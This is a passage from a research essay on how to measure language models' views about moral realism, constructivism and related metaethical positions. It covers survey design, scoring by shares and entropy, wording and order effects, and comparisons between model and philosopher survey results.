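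In their own design, participants first learn the difference between moral claims and claims about the nature of morality, and must pass two comprehension checks. They then complete five tasks about morality in general, followed by tasks about particular moral claims. In one of the general tasks, they choose among short descriptions of six theories: realism without God, realism based on God's will, cultural relativism, individual subjectivism (on which moral facts depend on what each person thinks), error theory and non-cognitivism. In another, they choose a metaphor for moral facts: discoveries, divine commandments, cultural inventions, individual inventions or illusions. In a third, they compare morality with other things, including science or mathematics, social conventions, personal taste and superstition.

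With this design, most participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. Many thought that moral truth depends both on their own beliefs and on the dominant beliefs in their culture. The students Goodwin and Darley tested, by contrast, had treated ethical statements as almost as objective as scientific facts. The participants differed, so the change of method may not explain the whole difference, but it is a reason not to rely on any single task.

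Researchers could give a model all of the general tasks with hardly any changes, and the metaphors and comparisons would help check whether it has merely learned which technical term sounds respectable. The list of theories includes relativism, which the PhilPapers question lacks, but omits constructivism, which the PhilPapers question includes. Each questionnaire therefore lacks an obvious answer for a model that holds the view it omits, and detecting both views would require a longer list.

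### Free answers and option probabilities

A list of options also suggests answers that a model might not have given on its own. Researchers can instead ask "Are there moral truths?", let the model write a paragraph, and have a person or another language model judge which position the paragraph expresses.

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, developed a statistical method for a related problem, measuring which of two actions a model chooses in a moral scenario. They define the probability that a model chooses an action as the total probability of all replies that express that choice. There are too many possible replies to list, so they sampled some and sorted them by choice. Because they had asked for very short answers, they could sort the replies with simple rules, checking first for an exact match, then for a common variation, then for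 matching word stems.

Rules like these would fail on a paragraph about metaethics. "Morality is something people work out together" could be constructivist or relativist, depending on whether they could all be wrong. So the judge needs written definitions and a category for answers that only survey the debate. At least two judges should classify the same answers independently, because even careful readers disagree about moral material. When Scherrer and colleagues had three people label which moral rules an action broke, all three agreed on 83% of the labels in clear-cut scenarios and 70% in ambiguous ones. A language model acting as judge could share the leaning of the model it is judging, so people should check a sample of its decisions.

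A researcher can give a base model a document that ends just before the answer, such as an exam question with five lettered options followed by "Answer:", and record the probability the model assigns to each letter as the next piece of text. Suppose the letters A to E get 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.04 and 0.01. Dividing each by their total, 0.50, gives shares of 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.08 and 0.02. The other half of the probability went to text that was not an answer. If the five letters had totalled only 0.02, the shares would still add up to 1 but would be almost meaningless.

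This method avoids the noise of sampling, but it requires access that companies often withhold. Scherrer and colleagues could not get these probabilities directly for GPT-4 or Claude v1.3, which is one reason they sampled. A base model's output also depends heavily on the text before it, so a single document cannot establish the model's overall leaning.

### Shares and entropy

However the answers are collected, the basic score is the share of runs in which the model chose each option. If a model answers the five-way question five times and picks constructivism four times and naturalist realism once, those options score 0.8 and 0.2.

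Entropy measures how spread out the answers are. The formula is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of each option and the sum runs over all the options. Options that nobody chose add nothing. In the example,

H = −(0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2) ≈ 0.26 + 0.46 = 0.72 bits.

With five options, the entropy of a model's answers ranges from 0, if it gives the same answer every time, to log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, if it chooses each option equally often.

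Entropy can't replace the shares because it doesn't show which options the model chose. Four answers for error theory and one for non-naturalism would also give 0.72 bits, although the model would lean towards a completely different view. Entropy also doesn't account for how similar the options are. A model that alternates between the two kinds of realism scores 1 bit, the same as one that alternates between one kind of realism and error theory, even though all of the first model's answers imply that there are objective moral truths.

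Five runs are also very few. A model that picks constructivism half the time would still pick it at least four times out of five in about 19% of such tests. A model with no preference among five options would use all five in only about 4% of tests, so its measured entropy would nearly always be too low. The result also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. At a temperature of zero, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so an entropy near zero can't be used to judge how strong its leaning is. Scherrer and colleagues used a temperature of 1.

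### Why one wording is not enough

Repeating a question will not help if its wording is producing the answer. Scherrer and colleagues gave 28 models 687 moral scenarios with a clearly better action and 680 without one. They asked about each scenario in three ways. The model had to reply with A or B, repeat its preferred action word for word, or answer yes or no when asked whether it preferred one action to the other. They also asked each question with the actions in the opposite order, which made six forms. For each form they sampled five replies in the clear scenarios and ten in the ambiguous ones, and they averaged the six results with equal weight.

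Three of OpenAI's smaller models were each quite certain of their answer to any one form of a question, but the answer often changed when the actions swapped places or the format changed. A researcher who had used only one form would have recorded a firm moral preference that was mostly a reaction to the layout. These models are long obsolete, and the scenarios concerned what to do rather than whether there are moral truths. Still, researchers can only find out whether a newer model has the same weakness on metaethics by varying the question.

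One imaginary model always picks the first option, so it chooses realism in half the forms and constructivism in the other half without leaning toward either. Another splits its answers evenly between the two views in every form. Both have average shares of 0.5 and 0.5, which give an entropy of 1 bit. But if we calculate the entropy for each form separately and then take the average, the first model scores 0 and the second scores 1. For each model, the difference between the entropy of the average shares and the average entropy of the forms measures how much the wording matters. Scherrer and colleagues base their measure of consistency on this difference.

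Question order may affect people's answers too. According to PhilPapers' *The Survey questions*, the organisers of the 2009 survey put the questions and options in a new random order each time. In the 2020 survey, among philosophers who chose a side, 80% endorsed cognitivism if they saw that question before one about whether concepts are innate, and 61% did if they saw it afterwards. The organisers had not predicted this effect and could not rule out chance. For models, a simple precaution is to start a new conversation for every question, as Scherrer and colleagues did, though real users often ask about morality partway through a long conversation.

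Averaging does not entirely remove the researcher's influence, because the researcher still chooses which wordings to include and how much weight to give each. Scherrer and colleagues acknowledge that different choices can lead to different conclusions, and that they used a narrow selection of three formats, all in English.

Refusals also have to be counted somehow. Some of their models declined to answer, so they added an instruction forbidding replies that began with "I cannot" or "As an AI language model". They left invalid answers out of the calculation, and if a model gave no valid answer to a form of the question, they recorded it as evenly split between the two actions. That rule is workable for choices between actions, but it would be a bad one for metaethics. A model that refuses to say whether there are moral truths may be following its developer's instructions about balance rather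 than being evenly split between realism and its rivals.

### What a probe should report

At a minimum, a study of a model's metaethical leaning should publish:

- the exact version of the model and the dates of the test, since a company can change a model without changing its name;
- the full text of every question, including any instruction that forbids refusals, and the orders in which the options appeared;
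- the number of runs for each wording and the temperature;
- the share of each option and the entropy, both for each wording and on average;
- the number of refusals and unclassifiable answers, counted separately from the choices;
- the answers to control questions about fact and taste, if the study uses disagreements;
- the judges' definitions and how often they agreed, if the answers were free, or the total probability of all the listed options, if they came from a base model.

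It should also publish the raw answers, so that researchers who classify constructivism differently can redo the sums.

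## What do models answer when asked whether there are moral truths?

The surveys published so far report only some of the items on that list, and their results seem to contradict each other. In one survey, all five models chose moral realism when the only alternative was anti-realism, but in another that offered five positions, more than half of the 38 models chose constructivism.

### Realism or anti-realism

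In January 2025, a user of the online forum LessWrong gave five models 40 questions from the 2020 PhilPapers Survey and posted their answers as *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*. The models were DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Grok-2. Each received the same prompt: "How would you answer these philosophical questions if you had opinions on them?"

All five models chose moral realism, and all five chose cognitivism on the question about moral judgments, which is the answer consistent with realism. Some of their one-line explanations used "realism" in its demanding sense. GPT-4o, for instance, answered that moral facts exist independently of human opinions. The 40 questions didn't include the five-way question, so the test can't show whether any of these models would have preferred constructivism.

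The words "if you had opinions" helped to get answers from models that might otherwise have replied that they had no opinions. But they also suggested a hypothetical speaker with opinions on Newcomb's problem and the analytic-synthetic distinction, who is probably a philosopher. Most philosophers are realists, so a model could have answered "realism" because it was a good guess about philosophers, without having any leaning when it speaks as an assistant.

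The post gives only one set of answers per model, which is too few to establish a leaning. The unanimity is also not very surprising, since five philosophers drawn at random from those who endorsed exactly one side of the question would all be realists about 17% of the time.

Some of the other 39 answers are more reassuring because they work as controls. All five models called the meaning of life subjective, and four called aesthetic value subjective (Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose a hybrid view), so the models were not simply picking whichever option sounded most objective. They also disagreed about what makes acts right, as realist philosophers do. DeepSeek-R1 chose deontology, Grok-2 chose consequentialism, GPT-4o and Claude chose virtue ethics, and Gemini combined consequentialism with deontology.

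However, if we ignore their hedges, all five models gave the same answer to 24 of the 40 questions, including whether zombies are possible and whether mental content depends on the environment. They may agree on realism more because they are similar in general than because of anything about morality.

A later survey points the same way. David Freeborn, a philosopher at Northeastern University's London campus, gave the PhilPapers questions to a range of models. Northeastern's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* quotes his article on the results. He found that the models "often agree with each other, even when the philosophers tend to disagree", which surprised him because companies market Claude and Grok as ideologically different. The quoted results include no figures on moral realism. The closest result is that models favoured reasons over value when asked which normative concept is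 basic, but this is weak evidence about realism because both realists and constructivists have built theories on reasons.

### Five positions

The Qualia Garden, a website that puts the same questions to people and AI models, asked 38 models the PhilPapers question, which has five options. Of the models, 53% chose constructivism, compared with about 20% of philosophers. Another 26% chose naturalist realism, compared with 30% of philosophers, and 13% chose non-naturalism, compared with 25% of philosophers. No model chose expressivism or error theory.

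If each model counted once, these percentages correspond to 20 models choosing constructivism, ten choosing naturalist realism and five choosing non-naturalist realism. The other three models, or 8%, could have refused, failed to give a usable answer or chosen something outside the list. Without them, constructivism has 57% and the two kinds of realism have 43% between them, so constructivism leads even when the realist options are combined. Among philosophers who endorsed exactly one option, 21.5% chose constructivism and 63.7% chose one of the two kinds of realism.

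It is at least as striking that no model chose expressivism or error theory. About 15% of the philosophers who endorsed exactly one option chose one of these two. If 35 models had each drawn an answer independently from the same distribution, the chance that none would choose either is less than one in 200. But models are not independent, as Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) point out about their own sample in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*. Models share training text and broadly similar post-training methods, and some are distilled from others, which means developers trained them on another model's output. The 38 models may therefore provide far fewer than 38 independent pieces of evidence.

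The percentages also don't show how consistently each model chose its answer. If the poll recorded only each model's most common answer, the figure for constructivism would be 53% whether the twenty models always picked it or picked it only slightly more often than naturalist realism.

The poll's caretaker, the gardener (2026), describes itself in its February posts as an AI that tends the project and is one of the minds the project maps. Its own answer is one of 38, so it can change a share by less than three percentage points. The gardener could affect the results more if it also had to classify unclear answers.

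### Absolute standards and human sources

Lopez-Sola and colleagues published the most carefully documented of these surveys in November 2026. They adapted the psychologist Mark Koltko-Rivera's scheme for describing people's worldviews into 42 questions with 119 possible answers, on subjects from free will to the purpose of sex. They asked eight models from six developers: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B. Each model answered every question ten times, which produced 3,360 answers before the researchers tried other prompts.

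The researchers sent each question separately, so that a model had no access to its earlier answers, and shuffled the options every time. They switched off extended thinking, the step-by-step reasoning that some models can do before replying, but asked for a brief justification with each choice. Even in the basic condition, every question came with an instruction telling the model that it was responding to a philosophical survey and should choose from the options provided. This framing is milder than asking it to imagine having opinions.

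One question is about whether moral standards are absolute or relative, and a model must choose one answer. The absolute answer is that there are "objective moral truths that apply regardless of cultural context". The relative answer is that standards are "culturally constructed and cannot be judged by an external standard". Another question is about where moral principles ultimately come from, and a model can choose both answers. One is that morality is "a human construction, arising from reason, empathy, social contracts, or evolutionary development", and the other is that it has a source beyond humans, such as a divine being or a cosmic order.

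Whether morality has a transcendent source was among the five points in the survey on which the models disagreed most, along with collectivism and whether prayer or magic can change the world. Each model had to select at least one source, human or transcendent, so the disagreement was between models that called morality purely human and models that selected a transcendent source, with or without a human one.

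Moral standards were not among the five topics the models disagreed about most. The models chose the relative answer more often after long conversations, and this was one of the largest changes in the survey, so they can't have been choosing it nearly every time at first. Most likely, they mostly chose the absolute answer at first. But most models may instead have split their answers between the two in similar proportions, which would also keep the differences between them small.

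The models' answers were generally fairly stable. Lopez-Sola and colleagues compared pairs of runs and counted how often the selected options differed. Two runs of the same model differed on 13% of questions on average, and runs of two different models differed on 22%. Claude Opus 5 was the most stable, at 5%, while two runs of DeepSeek V4 Flash differed on 21%, almost as often as runs of two different models. These averages cover all 42 questions, so answers to the moral ones could be more or less stable than the rest.

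Neither moral question is a good test of realism. An error theorist cannot answer the first truthfully, because she denies that there are objective moral truths but doesn't think that standards are beyond outside criticism. A naturalist realist has trouble with the second, because if the wrongness of torture consists in facts about suffering, it is neither a human construction nor transcendent. Constructivists can easily answer the second, since "a human construction, arising from reason" closely matches their view. The models' answers can't be compared with people's, because nobody has collected human answers to this version of the questionnaire.

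GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 are the newest models in any of these surveys, and none of the surveys covers the flagship models released in the last months of 2026. Other kinds of surveys don't fill this gap. In June 2026, for example, *The Economist* gave 25 leading models the World Values Survey, which measures social and cultural values, not views about moral truth.

### Can all of these answers be right?

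There is a contradiction only if a single model gives answers that cannot all be true, and the labels here overlap too much to show that. As the split among specialists suggests, someone can call herself a realist when the alternative is anti-realism and a constructivist when constructivism is on the list. How she answers depends on which kind of constructivist she is. Here is roughly how a follower of Korsgaard and a follower of Street might respond:

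| Question | Kantian constructivist | Humean constructivist |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism or anti-realism? | Realism, on the minimal definition | Anti-realism |
| Which of five positions? | Constructivism | Constructivism |
| Are moral standards absolute or relative? | Absolute | Relative, with reservations |
| Is the source of morality human or transcendent? | Human | Human |
| Is ethics objective? | Probably yes | No |

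A model that gave all the answers in the middle column would look like a realist on the first question and an anti-realist on the fourth without changing its position. Most of the survey results fit that column fairly well. A leaning toward realism on one questionnaire and toward constructivism on another could therefore reflect a single position, though this doesn't show that models are Kantians.

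The two surveys could describe the same population, provided that most constructivist models count their view as a kind of realism. Suppose the Qualia Garden's 38 models had faced the two-way question instead. The 15 realists would presumably have chosen realism, so the result would depend on the 20 constructivists. If all 20 also chose realism, 92% of the models would be realists, and five picked at random would all be realists about two times in three. That would happen about one time in ten if the constructivists split evenly, and less than once in a hundred if they all chose anti-realism.

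Philosophers don't seem to classify constructivism as realism. Among those who endorsed exactly one option, the share choosing realism was about seven percentage points higher on the two-way question than on the five-way one. If the expressivists and error theorists chose anti-realism on the two-way question, this suggests that only about a third of constructivists chose realism. If the same fraction of constructivists among the 38 models did so, five models picked at random from the 38 would all be realists only about one time in twenty. So if the difference is purely verbal, either models use "realism" more loosely than philosophers do or the LessWrong result is partly due to chance. Five models are too few to tell, and the groups of philosophers who answered the two questions were not identical.

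The models may also have changed. Those in the LessWrong test date from January 2025 or earlier, while the Qualia Garden poll included models released about a year later. Developers revise post-training between versions, so a new version could easily lean toward constructivism where its predecessor leaned toward realism. Both the models and the answer options differed between the two surveys, so comparing the results can't separate their effects.

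The only evidence that compares the same model's answers across different sets of options is weak. It comes from Opper, an AI vendor that publishes debates in which models vote on a question after reading one another's arguments. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate* on the strongest metaethical position, six models chose from the same five options as the philosophers. Three voted for constructivism, including Claude Opus 4.6, two for naturalist realism and one for expressivism. In another Opper debate with different options, Claude Opus 4.6 voted that moral facts are "objective features of reality". It also voted for "objective" on Opper's general question about the nature of morality, although GPT-5, GLM 5 and a Gemini model argued for subjectivity.

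Claude's first two answers are hard to reconcile, even for a Kantian constructivist. She could call moral truths objective because they bind every rational agent, but calling them features of reality suggests that they existed before anyone reasoned about them. The two answers come closer to an outright contradiction than any others in these surveys. But Claude voted only once on each question, each time after reading different arguments from a different group of models, so those arguments could explain the change as well as the answer options could.

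Other models' positions also varied between debates. Gemini argued for constructivism in the five-way debate. In the debate on whether moral facts are objective, Claude cited Gemini 3.1 Pro in support of the view that abolishing slavery corrected a mistake. But in the debate on whether there is an objective morality, Gemini 3.1 Pro voted no and cited Claude Opus 4.6 for support, according to Opper's record. Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, argued for constructivism in the first debate and, in its K2.5 version, for objective morality in the last. Sonar Pro was more consistent, voting for naturalist realism in the first debate and arguing for objective morality in the last.

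In another of these debates, Opper asked five models whether ethics is objective, yes or no. Four voted no, and only Claude Opus 4.8 voted yes. The LessWrong test also offered two options, but its result was nearly the opposite, which counts against the simple idea that offering two options makes models look realist. In one reply, the model grouped constructivism with expressivism and error theory, as views that explain moral talk without objective moral facts. A model that classifies constructivism this way has a reason to vote no even if it would otherwise choose constructivism.

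The wording of the options therefore seems to matter more than their number. Each of these questions has two options, but the same constructivist could choose either one, depending on how they are worded. She can accept "moral realism" on the minimal definition, but "objective" is harder for her to accept, particularly if she follows Street. If the only alternative to objective truth is that nobody can criticise another culture's standards, as in the worldview survey, she may well choose objective truth because she finds the alternative worse.

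A better test would put both PhilPapers questions to the same models, many times each and in separate conversations, and would include models from early 2025 as well as recent ones. If the difference comes from the answer options, the old models should choose constructivism on the five-way question and the new ones should choose realism on the two-way question. If the models have changed, the new ones should choose anti-realism more often than the old ones on the two-way question. Both explanations could be partly true, and the same results would show the size of each effect.

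Researchers could also ask the five-way question without constructivism as an option. If most of the constructivist answers moved to naturalist realism, those models could reasonably be counted as realists of a loose kind, and the LessWrong result would look typical. If they moved to expressivism, the unanimous choice of realism would look more like a product of old models and a small sample. Adding relativism as an option would be just as useful, because some of the constructivist answers may have come from models that lean toward relativism.

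## Do the models understand the question?

Some of the constructivist answers in the Qualia Garden poll may not be about moral truth. Several models that chose constructivism gave as their reason that developers and training data had built their moral outputs. That is accurate, but it doesn't support constructivism, which is a claim about moral truth rather than about where a model's outputs come from.

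### From a view's origin to its truth

Written out in full, the reasoning would go like this:

1. Developers and training data produced the model's moral outputs.
2. So the model's moral views are constructed.
3. So moral truths are constructed.
4. So constructivism is correct.

Step 2 is fine if "constructed" only means "made". Step 3 changes the subject from how the model came to say that torture is wrong to what would make that statement true. The same developers and data produced the model's statement that seven times eight is 56, but they didn't make it true. If a history of training showed that moral truths are constructed, it would show the same about the truths of multiplication and chemistry.

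Step 4 has its own problem, because constructivism requires suitable reasoning, and a developer's actual choice of training examples may have been badly reasoned or rushed to meet a deadline. If torture were wrong because a company had trained its model to say so, that would be a kind of relativism in which the company sets the standard.

A woman who learned from her grandmother that cruelty is wrong can hold any of the five positions on moral truth. If she is a realist, she would say her grandmother taught her a truth, and if she is an error theorist, a mistake. An answer that stops at "my moral views came from my training" is likewise compatible with all five positions, so it describes the model without answering the question about moral truth.

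Lu (2026) argues in *Meta-ethics and AI* that even if an AI's ethics had a very different origin from ours, it would not follow that each is true only relative to whoever holds it. One side could be wrong, or the two might converge if both tested their judgments against reasons and counterexamples.

Origins can matter in a less direct way. If the process that produced a belief had nothing to do with whether the belief is true, learning this is a reason to trust the belief less. Street uses this idea in a well-known argument against realism. Natural selection shaped human moral attitudes by favouring those that helped our ancestors reproduce. If moral truths are independent of our attitudes, a match between the two would be a remarkable coincidence, so realists must either explain the match or doubt most of their moral beliefs. Street thinks it more plausible that moral truths depend on our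 attitudes.

A model could make a parallel argument about training, but the argument would also need the premises that training is insensitive to moral truth and that the model's moral outputs are mostly right anyway. An explanation that mentions only training supplies neither premise. The first premise is doubtful, because developers choose examples partly for being morally better than the alternatives.

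### How much of the constructivist lead depends on this?

An exact count would be difficult because an explanation can mention training in passing but be based on something else. If "several" means four to seven, then about a fifth to a third of the roughly twenty constructivist answers depend on the faulty inference.

If we drop those answers and keep the 15 realist ones, constructivism has 13 to 16 of the remaining 28 to 31 answers, or about half. That is still more than double its share among philosophers who endorsed exactly one option. We would have to drop 16 of the twenty constructivist answers to bring its share down to the philosophers' level, but only five to eliminate its lead over the two kinds of realism combined.

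This calculation is stricter on constructivism than on realism, since some of the realist answers may rest on bad reasons too. It also assumes that the explanations give the real reasons for the answers. But an explanation is just more text from the model, which might have picked constructivism even if it had never mentioned its training.

There is some evidence that constructivism attracts models for better reasons. The question in Opper's *Which of the following meta-ethical positions is strongest?* is about the theories, which gives a model little reason to discuss its own history, and constructivism still won three of the six votes. Sonar Pro, which voted for naturalist realism, described its opponents as grounding morality in practical reason, which is a fair description of constructivism. It objected that the view risks circularity, or relativism if deliberative procedures vary, which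 is close to Shafer-Landau's dilemma. Six models that had read one another's arguments are a small sample, but this exchange was at least about the theories themselves.

### Wrong definitions and loose ones

Other answers in the Qualia Garden poll contain plain mistakes. Granite 4.0 Micro, a small model from IBM, defined non-naturalism as the expression of attitudes. That is expressivism, so the poll would count a vote for non-naturalism on Granite's definition as realist when it was really expressivist. No model chose expressivism by name, so even one such vote would mean the poll wrongly shows no support for it.

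Larger models are less likely to get a textbook definition wrong, but they can still be tripped up by words with several accepted meanings, and "objective" is the worst of these. In Opper's *is ethics objective?*, Claude Opus 4.8 voted yes because some moral judgments are true or false whatever any one person believes. This is a much weaker claim than realism. The price of a diamond is also objective by that test. Claude also listed the requirements of social cooperation among the standards that make ethics objective, which a constructivist or even a relativist could accept. Its answer may therefore be compatible with those of some models that voted no.

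### Do the answers fit together?

A model can memorise definitions, so checking whether its answers to related questions are consistent is more informative than asking for them. Realists think that some moral judgments are true, while non-cognitivists deny that moral judgments are beliefs. Someone who chooses both positions has probably misunderstood at least one of them, unless they are a quasi-realist.

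*What does AI believe in?* describes an experiment from December 2022 that happens to include this check. The researcher asked four OpenAI models 30 questions from Bourget and Chalmers's earlier survey of philosophers. One wording asked which position was more persuasive, and a second asked which was more rationally justified. Two small models, text-curie-001 and text-babbage-001, chose realism and non-cognitivism. The strongest model, text-davinci-003, gave no definite answer on realism. On moral judgment, it gave no definite answer under the first wording and chose cognitivism under the second.

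The two small models gave the same incompatible pair of answers under both wordings, so checking only whether their answers were stable would have missed the inconsistency. Babbage also chose the first listed option on more than half of the questions, including the one on realism, so it may have been responding to the order of the options.

According to the paper, the strongest model matched the philosophers on 53% of the questions, or 90% if an indefinite answer on either side counts as a match. The second figure is far too high because it counts text-davinci-003's failure to answer on realism as agreement with the philosophers' realism.

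The same experiment includes an easily spotted misunderstanding of a question about philosophical zombies, imaginary beings physically identical to us but without consciousness. When the question used only the word "zombies", the strongest model called them metaphysically possible under the first wording. When the researcher added the word "philosophical", it called them inconceivable. The researcher attributed the first answer to the model interpreting "zombies" as the horror-film kind. If a model misread "realism", there would be no such obvious clue.

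Those four models are obsolete. The five in the January 2025 LessWrong test did better, and all of them paired realism with cognitivism. Their brief explanations were mostly sound. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, explained cognitivism as the view that moral judgments express beliefs "rather than mere emotions". But a model could also pass without understanding either position, by giving philosophers' most popular answer to every question.

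Other answers in *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey* are less consistent with each other. GPT-4o accepted the psychological view of personal identity, which holds that a person survives as long as the right mental continuity does. But it also said that a teletransporter, which destroys your body and builds a perfect copy elsewhere, would kill you because the new body is a replica. DeepSeek-R1 chose deontology and added that rules guide action "even in trolley scenarios", but when asked about the trolley problem itself, it diverted the trolley and gave a consequentialist justification. Many deontologists would also divert the trolley, but they would justify it differently.

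The question on moral motivation is closer to metaethics. GPT-4o chose internalism, the view that moral judgments necessarily motivate the people who make them, and explained that these judgments are connected to our values and desires. But if the motivation comes from desires separate from the judgment, that supports externalism, the opposing view.

Nobody appears to have published a check of this kind on the leading models of late 2026. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) used 115,000 pairs of prompts to measure how consistently models express beliefs about real-life controversies, but a model could be perfectly consistent about gun control and still confuse expressivism with non-naturalism.

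Conditional questions would make a better test, because a model can answer them correctly whichever view it favors. One example is "If error theory is correct, are moral judgments beliefs?" The answer is yes, but a model that had only learned that cognitivism tends to appear alongside realism might answer no. A researcher could also describe a person's views without naming the position and ask the model to identify it.

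### People misread these questions too

A low score on such tests would not make models unusual. Bush and Moss (2020) argue in *Misunderstanding Metaethics* that most participants in studies of ordinary metaethics don't interpret the questions as the researchers intend. They reexamined how the students in Goodwin and Darley's study explained why somebody might disagree with them about a moral claim. Goodwin and Darley had discarded only seven responses as misreadings. Bush and Moss, who had 100 of the 102 responses, judged that 44% were misreadings and another 15% were unclear. Only about 41% attributed the disagreement to a difference in moral attitudes.

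Many students had imagined different circumstances. One supposed that a person who saw nothing wrong with robbing a bank must be thinking of some extreme situation. Others condemned the person for having a misplaced conscience, which could mean either having bad values or having good ones and ignoring them.

Uncertainty causes a different misreading. Beebe asked people about a disagreement over whether Julius Caesar drank wine on his 21st birthday, and 45% of his American participants said that both sides could be correct. It is unlikely that nearly half of them were relativists about such a fact. Bush and Moss suggest that they meant either side could be right, because nobody can know. Only 8% said that both sides could be correct about whether New York is further north than Los Angeles, which anyone can look up.

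In the disagreement task, a model might answer "neither need be mistaken" about euthanasia merely because the question is hard. This matters because that answer looked like the task's most informative one. Researchers should therefore add a question about an unknowable fact, such as one about Caesar's wine, to the controls. If a model answers that both sides could be correct about the wine too, its answer about euthanasia is poor evidence of anti-realism.

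Asking directly about objectivity didn't work any better. Bush and Moss asked 57 American adults to explain in their own words what it means to say that moral truth is objective. The intended meaning was that moral truth doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. One of the two judges ultimately found this meaning in three people's answers, and the other found it in none. About 40% described something closer to the opposite, such as that everyone has different views on what is moral. Others said that an objective judgment is an unbiased one, which is a standard use of the word and close to the sense OpenAI probably intended in its first Model Spec.

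The judges were strict enough to hesitate over "it means it's a fact, not an opinion", because a relativist can also believe in moral facts. A more lenient reader would have accepted it. People can also use a word competently without being able to define it, as most of us do with "because". So the study probably underestimates how many people have some grasp of the idea, but only very lenient judging would raise the count from three people out of 57 to a majority.

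Recent language models, by contrast, can usually define "objective" as a philosopher would but tend to make mistakes when they have to apply it, so asking for a definition is too easy a test. Models have also learned the word from people, including specialists, who use it in all of these ways. Moss et al. (2025) point out that researchers in this field have used different terms for the same positions and the same terms for different ones.

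### Whose morality is the question about?

The question "Is morality objective?" is ambiguous in one more way when a model answers it. Lu distinguishes questions about human ethics from questions about what he calls AI's own ethics, and notes that humans and AI systems could each ask both. A model could therefore take the question to be about the moral claims people make or about the moral standpoint of AI systems. The answer "Developers and training data built my moral outputs" is at least relevant to the second reading, but only answers to the first can be compared with philosophers' answers to the PhilPapers Survey.

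Lu argues that to have its own ethics, an AI would need to work out its own moral principles, form intentions based on them, and revise them when it found inconsistencies. He thinks that current language models do none of this, and that the ethics they display extends their designers' ethics. His argument relies heavily on the fact that models predict the next piece of text, which many people would find unconvincing, since a system could in principle reason by predicting text. But the distinction between a model's own ethics and its designers' ethics doesn't depend on that argument. If he is right about current models, their statements about their own ethics describe their designers' work. Even if he is wrong, the question could be about either kind of ethics, and a researcher needs to know which one the model answered about.

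Lu also says that most existing models describe their view of human ethics as pluralism, the view that there are several basic moral values, all universally true, which can conflict. Neither the two-way nor the five-way PhilPapers question offers this as an option. Pluralism is mainly a view about how many basic values there are, and a realist or a constructivist could hold it, so a model that answers "pluralism" when asked about the status of morality may have answered a different question.

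### A question with fewer readings

A better wording would say whose moral claims it is about and exclude the questions that people and models tend to answer instead. For example:

> This question is about moral claims that anyone might make, such as "torturing someone for fun is wrong". It is not about how you or anyone else came to make such claims, how many people agree with them, or how sure anyone can be. Which statement is closest to the truth?
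>
> - Some moral claims are true, and what makes them true does not depend on what anyone thinks, feels or would accept after reasoning.
> - Some moral claims are true because agents would accept them after suitable reasoning.
> - Moral claims are true or false only relative to a culture, a person or some other standard.
> - Moral claims express attitudes and do not describe facts.
> - Moral claims try to describe facts, but none of them is true.
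> - None of these, or I have no view.

The options leave out the technical names, so a model can't choose constructivism just because the word suggests that somebody built something. They also merge the two kinds of realism and include relativism, so anyone comparing the models with philosophers would have to add together the philosophers' shares for the two kinds of realism and allow for relativism as an extra option.

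Researchers could then ask a separate question, "Where did the moral views you express come from?", so that the model can discuss its training there. A third question could be whether those views might be mistaken even if its developers intended them. The answer would show whether the model treats its developers' choices as settling what is right.

Bush and Moss warn that explaining philosophical distinctions to people may change the views researchers are trying to measure. This is less of a worry with models, which were trained on a great deal of philosophy, but the definitions could still make one option sound more attractive. Researchers should give the same models both the old and new wording, in separate conversations, and follow the new wording with comprehension questions like those Pölzler and Wright gave their participants. To isolate the effect of the reference to training, they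 could also test the old wording with only the sentence about origins added. If constructivism lost five or more of its twenty votes in that version, the faulty inference would be a likely explanation.

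## Do the answers hold up outside the questionnaire?

When a model that understands all five positions picks constructivism, that shows only how it answers a questionnaire. Outside a study, users phrase the question in their own words, mention their own views, give the model a role to play, or bring up morality after a long conversation about something else. Researchers have tested few of these variations with questions about moral truth, so much of the evidence comes from questions about politics and about right and wrong.

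### Wording and order

In early 2024, researchers who wanted to know a model's politics often used the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions and no neutral option. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that ten of twelve such studies had instructed models to pick one of the listed answers. Without that instruction, all ten models they tested often gave no usable answer, and four never gave one. In a sample of 100 unusable replies, the model said it couldn't express an opinion in 95 and argued both sides in 63. A forced choice between realism and anti-realism may likewise hide that a model would normally decline to choose.

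Small changes in wording also changed the answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when asked for its thoughts, and disagreed when asked for its view. Across ten nearly identical wordings, it contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral 7B did so on 14. When Röttger and colleagues asked the same two models to write blog posts and opinion pieces instead, each model went from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on about a third of the propositions. Neither model went from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any proposition, so some of the agreement on the questionnaire probably came from its format.

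Yet both models stayed on the economic left and the libertarian side under all ten wordings of the multiple-choice test. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study by David Rozado that also found that models lean the same way politically across different questionnaires. A model's exact position can therefore change with a synonym while its general direction stays the same.

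Those models are obsolete, but later work has found something similar. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models three questionnaires designed for people, on sexism, racism and morality. Rephrasing the items had little effect, and most models were about as consistent as the 150 Americans who answered both versions. Reversing the order of the answer options had a much larger effect. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 28% on the racism questionnaire. A survey that always lists realism first could therefore get a very different result from one that lists it last, at least with small models like these.

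Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, had models rate moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale and then reworded a sample of the dilemmas. The most likely rating was the same across three wordings in only 50 to 75% of dilemmas, depending on the model. But each model's ranking of the dilemmas, by how strongly it favoured one option over the other, hardly changed.

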